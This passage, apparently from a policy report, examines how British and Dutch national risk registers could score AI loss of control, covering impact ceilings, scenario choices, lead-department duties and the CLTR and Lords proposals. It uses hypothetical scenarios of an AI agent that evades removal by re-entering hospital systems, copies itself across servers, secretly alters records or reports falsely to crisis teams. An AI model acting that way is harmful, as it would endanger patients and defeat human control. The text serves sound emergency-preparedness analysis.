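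This can reverse the ranking of two risks. Suppose one disaster has a 1% chance of killing 10,001 people within five years, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing a million. Multiplying chance by deaths gives about 100 expected deaths for the first and 1,000 for the second. On the Dutch diagram both have impact E, but the first has likelihood C and the second B, so the first appears to be the greater risk.

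The ceiling on impact scores matters little for most entries, because an emergency that kills 10,000 people already requires a government's full response. It matters more for AI because some experts worry mainly about outcomes far above it. A scored entry would work well for a hospital emergency but poorly for a permanent loss of human control, for which RAND's separate assessment of global catastrophes is a better model.

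### What reviewers have said about the method

Researchers and parliamentarians had criticised national risk assessments before anyone proposed an AI entry. In 2021 a House of Lords committee on extreme risks argued that Britain paid too much attention to individual, well-understood emergencies, and called for more general resilience to unforeseen shocks. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the British method and recommended exploring several scenarios for a risk instead of relying on a single worst case.

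In a broader criticism published in Risk Analysis in 2023, the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson used a sample of risks to show that rankings depend on choices governments rarely justify, such as how far ahead to look, how heavily to discount future harm and which scenario to assess. They also found that national assessments leave out almost all of the largest dangers, including threats to human survival. Even under cautious assumptions that counted only harm to people alive at the time, these dangers seemed to matter far more than their omission suggests. Boyd and Wilson wanted governments to discuss the assumptions with experts and the public before ranking risks.

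The British government had meanwhile changed its method. It says the Lords inquiry and the academy's work both informed what it calls the most substantial review since the assessment began. In the 2023 register, officials extended the period for non-malicious risks to five years, added a measure of the government's ability to deliver services, and removed chronic risks. After Covid-19, they promised to include "multiple and varied scenarios", in the words of the 2025 edition.

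These changes have mixed effects on how loss of control could be scored. The longer period can raise the likelihood score of an accidental scenario, because a 10% chance over five years scores a 4 while the equivalent 4.1% chance over two years scores a 3. The new measure would count the harm if an AI system stopped benefit payments, and using several scenarios would let officials describe both brief and persistent escapes. But separating chronic from acute risks left AI, classified as a single chronic risk, in a document without scores. The ceiling also remained, with the top band for deaths in 2025 still starting just above 1,000.

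Boyd and Wilson's criticism also applies to supporters of an AI entry. Someone who wants a high score can choose the five-year period over two years, the ordinary average over the geometric mean, and a scenario just below the ceiling over a more extreme event. Someone who wants a low score can do the reverse. Officials should settle those choices before they ask the experts for estimates.

### A good score may not be enough

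A scenario could satisfy all four claims and still be left out of a register. Under the older British rules, officials could reject a risk if a more likely one would have similar effects. For example, they could have rejected a loss-of-control scenario that forced hospitals to work on paper, because ransomware already does that.

In his written answer on loss of control, Jarvis also said that officials keep all the risks under review to ensure that they are "the most appropriate scenarios to inform emergency preparedness". This criterion concerns how useful a scenario is for planning, so an official could accept an estimate of 10% likelihood and 90 deaths for loss of control and still conclude that the plan for ransomware would be adequate.

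British officials add a second scenario to an existing risk if its impacts would be substantially different or it would need significantly different planning, as they did with the regional power outage. They could add loss of control as a second scenario under digital resilience failure, without deciding whether AI should have its own entry.

Supporters of scoring loss of control as an acute risk would have to show that it requires different planning from ordinary ransomware. In the hospital scenario, restoring the backups would not help while other copies of the agent could still break in. The hospitals would need cloud companies in several countries to search their servers at the same time, and an ordinary ransomware plan might not cover who should contact those companies.

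## What difference the classification makes

If British officials added the invented hospital scenario to the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a department would have to plan for an AI agent that keeps breaking back into hospital systems. Local emergency planners would receive the scenario, and the Cabinet Office would check whether the country could cope with it. The government could also do all of this for a chronic risk, but classifying a risk as chronic does not require it to.

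### What an acute entry sets in motion

A lead government department has to plan for each NSRA risk it owns. Its secretary of state answers to Parliament for the department's performance, and the Cabinet Office wants departments to explain in their annual reports how they manage their risks.

Officials have already divided up the work for a national power outage. The energy department would focus on restoring supply with NESO, while other departments dealt with the effects on their own sectors, such as schools and hospitals. The Cabinet Office would coordinate them and send an alert to people's phones telling them to listen to Radio 2 or Radio 4. For an AI emergency, officials would similarly need to decide in advance which department calls the AI company, which calls the cloud providers, and how the public can recognise a genuine announcement if fake ones are circulating.

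Officials also test their preparations through the National Capabilities Assessment, which compares the government's ability to respond with a set of worst cases called planning assumptions. According to the Cabinet Office, the 2026 assessment covered 23 capabilities, and a separate team challenged the work. If none of the worst cases involves an AI agent, officials have little reason to ask whether several cloud companies could search their servers on the same night.

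The government shares the NSRA and the planning assumptions with the devolved governments and local responders, including the local resilience forums. The Welsh Government adapts the risks for its own classified register. Since 2024, officials have assessed how ready the forums are for emergencies such as cyber attacks, telecoms failures and large numbers of deaths. For infrastructure operators, the 2025 register includes more than 60 risks that relate directly to critical infrastructure.

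Officials update the NSRA in several cycles a year. If they raise a risk's impact rating substantially, that risk becomes a priority for national exercises, according to the UK Government's (2025) progress report on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry.

The duties of lead departments are not fully settled. The government promised to publish what it expects of them by the end of 2025, then moved the date to autumn 2026. Ed de Minckwitz, a former chief of staff in the Cabinet Office, warned the National Resilience Committee against letting departments "mark their own homework" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He added that when one department is responsible for a risk, others sometimes assume they need not worry about its knock-on effects. That would be a serious weakness in an AI emergency, because hospitals, banks and ports might all use the same AI system.

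Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, defended the lead department model to the same committee. He argued that departments hold the legal powers and that a country that ran every response from one place might manage only one crisis at a time.

### What the chronic label requires

The Cabinet Office expects the government to act on chronic risks too, but mostly through policy and before an emergency happens. The mitigations in the Chronic Risks Analysis are only examples.

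In 2025 the Cabinet Office promised guidance on using the analysis in local risk assessments. Local emergency planners can already use the AI entry to think about how cyber attacks might change, but it does not give the number of days a hospital should be able to work without its computers.

| | Acute risk | AI as a chronic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A lead government department | Owners identified through the separate, unpublished AI risk register |
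| Main duty | Arrange planning, response and recovery | Adjust strategy, policy or operations |
| Who sees the assessment | Local responders receive the NSRA; the public can read the register | Anyone can read the published entry; the full analysis is classified |
| Review | Several update cycles a year | New edition before the end of the Parliament |
| Testing | Capability assessments and exercises | Mainly through the acute risks that AI could worsen |

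Listing AI as an acute risk would probably change emergency plans more than research budgets. The government found £115 million for AI biosecurity and agent incidents without an acute entry on AI. It also commissioned a three-year research programme on nature and security after assessing biodiversity loss, another chronic risk, as a threat to national security.

Some spending addresses both kinds of risk. The government is investing £4.2 billion over three years in flood and coastal defences, which reduce the damage from individual storms and help the country adapt to climate change.

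### What a score leads to in the Netherlands

A Dutch score leads less directly to a plan, because the government sets its priorities separately, in the security strategy. A scored AI scenario would let ministers compare an AI emergency with a flood or a pandemic on the same diagram. They can still act on a slow-building threat that has no score, but they have only a description of it to weigh against the scores of other risks.

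The Dutch can also study resilience without scoring a particular threat. According to the Cabinet Office, RAND developed a matrix for the Netherlands in which experts judge how well a system can prepare for a shock, absorb it, recover and adapt. They do this separately for physical, information, cognitive and social risks. A hospital with good generators might do well on physical risks but badly on cognitive ones if its staff had forgotten how to work without an AI system.

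### How the pandemic entry helped and misled

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country, with its worst case based on influenza, had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

A less prominent entry may have been just as misleading. The register listed other emerging infectious diseases separately from flu, and in the 2017 edition officials estimated that one could cause up to 100 deaths. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, cites this figure in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*. Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. Someone who read both entries in 2017 could reasonably have concluded that only flu needed a national plan.

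In the 2023 register, officials still assumed that 4% of people with symptoms would need hospital treatment and that 2.5% of cases would be fatal. CLTR traced both figures to a 2011 flu strategy. The government's modelling advisers had written in November 2018 that they could not rule out a higher death rate.

The Inquiry made ten recommendations in its first report, including better risk assessment, stronger leadership from the Cabinet Office, and regular use of "red teams", outsiders who look for flaws in a plan. In response, the UK Government gave the Cabinet Office joint leadership of risks that would affect all of society. The Cabinet Office has since written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, with rough thresholds for taking over the response. Ministers declined to create the independent statutory body the Inquiry wanted, because they thought the government should remain responsible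 for its own plans. They chose panels of outside experts instead, and the Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December 2025.

The government also held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, and used its initial findings in a new preparedness strategy in March 2026. Listing a risk can help by assigning the risk to a department, prompting people to rehearse the response, and giving officials a document to correct when they find a mistake.

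An AI entry could mislead planners in the same way as the flu scenario. They might build the worst case around an agent that copies itself to other servers, and prepare well for finding the copies. But the real emergency might begin with a system that has quietly altered patient records for eight months, so that the hospitals' backups are wrong too. The Cabinet Office is reviewing the NSRA's method, partly so that assessors consider several scenarios for a risk, and plans to start applying the lessons in 2027. It has also begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot that would test the country's capabilities against a broader range of scenarios.

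### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposals

CLTR pointed out in 2023 that AI was missing from the acute risks. Its examples of acute effects were accidents, cyber attacks and false information that AI could make worse, so it mainly described AI as an amplifier of other risks. It also wanted the register to name a department for each risk, set deadlines for mitigations and explain how they would be audited. The 2020 edition briefly described what the government was doing about each risk, but officials left most of that out in 2023.

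For chronic risks, CLTR asked for an assessment that looked 15 to 25 years ahead and included extreme outcomes. The AI entry the government published two years later gives no dates for its trends and leaves out loss of control.

In September 2025 CLTR published a report on preparing for AI security incidents. Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes a framework based on Britain's approach to biological security. CLTR wants the government to obtain information about threats from advanced AI, reduce the known ones, rehearse with AI companies and be able to act quickly in a crisis. It proposes a national AI security strategy and a law that would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to a model. Companies would also have to report serious incidents.

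CLTR argues that today's safeguards depend too heavily on voluntary commitments, and that the government lacks the powers to intervene. The second point has good support, because the Cabinet Office acknowledged much the same two months earlier. It wrote that the government has few legal means to intervene quickly without a company's consent when the company's behaviour might cause an emergency, except in heavily regulated sectors such as energy. Officials are considering new powers as part of a review of the Civil Contingencies Act, the main law on emergency planning. The review is due to report in March 2027.

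CLTR also cites Covid-19 as a reason to prepare for unlikely disasters with severe effects. The example supports preparing for such disasters in general, but it is weaker evidence for preparing for AI disasters, because pandemics had happened many times before.

Without new powers, a department responsible for an acute AI risk could write a careful plan and still depend on a company's goodwill to carry it out. But if ministers had the power to restrict a model, they might cause a second emergency by cutting off one that ambulance services relied on to send out crews. Before using the power, they would need a list of the services that depend on each major model.

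CLTR had already called for incident reporting in 2024, when it warned that the technology department might not learn about many AI incidents, including failures in public services, according to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*. Incident reports would help assessors estimate the likelihood of loss of control, for which they have almost no historical record.

In February 2026 CLTR published a prototype "observatory" for detecting worrying autonomous behaviour by AI systems in real use. A report on how the government can govern the risk of loss of control followed a day later, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI*. The government has since moved towards CLTR's position by promising in October to look at the reporting of near misses, though this falls short of a legal duty.

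### The Lords inquiry of 2026

The House of Lords appointed its National Resilience Committee on 27 January 2026 (Hazards Forum, 2026), and the committee reported on 16 November. It thinks the government "appears complacent", and counts dozens of resilience committees, strategies and plans, most of them unconnected. On AI, it quotes the head of MI5, who said the technology was "supercharging" risks ranging from cyber attacks to the development of biological weapons. That remark describes AI as an amplifier of other risks, much as the register does.

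The committee's recommendations are mostly about getting people to act on known risks. They include a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, and a legal footing and stable funding for local resilience forums, according to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026). Ford's *Lords inquiry finds councils left out of emergency planning* (2026) reports that the peers also found central government was holding back councils' efforts to prepare. A forum short of money or information would struggle to use a new AI scenario, however well officials had scored it.

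Two other recommendations could improve preparation for AI without any change to the register. The committee wants legal duties for businesses essential to national resilience, with regular stress tests across sectors. A bank, a hospital trust and a port could use a stress test to find out what would happen if their shared AI supplier failed. Martin (2026) reports in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the committee also wants ministers to widen cyber security regulation.

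### The case for relying on existing plans

McGuinness argued to the committee against planning for one threat at a time. In his experience, managers who hear about a specific threat tend to decide it probably won't happen to them. If the government instead tells them they must keep their service running whatever happens, they think about how to do it. The same preparations may help with Russian interference, bad weather or civil disobedience.

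The argument is especially strong for AI because experts disagree widely about the likelihood. A hospital that can work on paper for 12 days is safer whether the chance of loss of control is 0.1% or 20%. Its managers also avoid the influenza mistake of tying their plan to one cause. Officials would not have to spend months arguing over an AI score while hospitals lacked basic protection against ransomware.

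The government already works partly in this way. In the 2026 register, officials added more information about the consequences that many risks share.

Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, objected that people need a reason to act. That is probably true, but the reason need not be AI. A hospital board might pay for a week of paper drills because ransomware had just closed the hospital in the next town.

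Still, planning only for the consequences AI shares with other hazards would miss some of its effects. Unlike a storm, which passes on its own, an AI agent that keeps returning could prolong the emergency until officials and companies find every copy.

Responders may also depend on the technology that has failed. McGuinness noted that organisations increasingly use AI to combine their data and work out what is happening. If a crisis team's AI system gave false but plausible reports, the team could send help to the wrong hospitals. A standard plan for computer outages is less useful in that situation because the computers seem to be working.

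AI-generated disinformation can also make a familiar emergency harder to manage. Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found the government's crisis plans were not equipped for the speed and scale of such material after events such as terrorist attacks. The researchers want clear protocols for responding. Officials could add these to existing plans without a separate entry on loss of control, because the danger comes mostly from people misusing AI.

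Speed is also a problem. De Minckwitz told the National Resilience Committee that the "time to exploit" a computer weakness had fallen from nine months in 2022 to nine hours. He works for a company that sells risk and AI governance systems to government, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but ministers have also described rapid progress in AI's cyber abilities. A plan that requires three meetings before anyone can disconnect a network may be too slow.

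An acute entry or a general emergency plan would do little about a gradual loss of control. If ambulance services slowly lose the staff who can dispatch crews without AI, the remedy is to keep training people for years before anything goes wrong. Classifying the risk as chronic suits that work well, provided a department is required to do it.

Officials could run an exercise to test whether existing plans are enough for a sudden loss of control. A hospital trust, its software supplier and a cloud company would follow the current ransomware plan while the organisers reinfected a clean server every few hours. If the participants still regained control, the case for a separate AI entry would be weaker.
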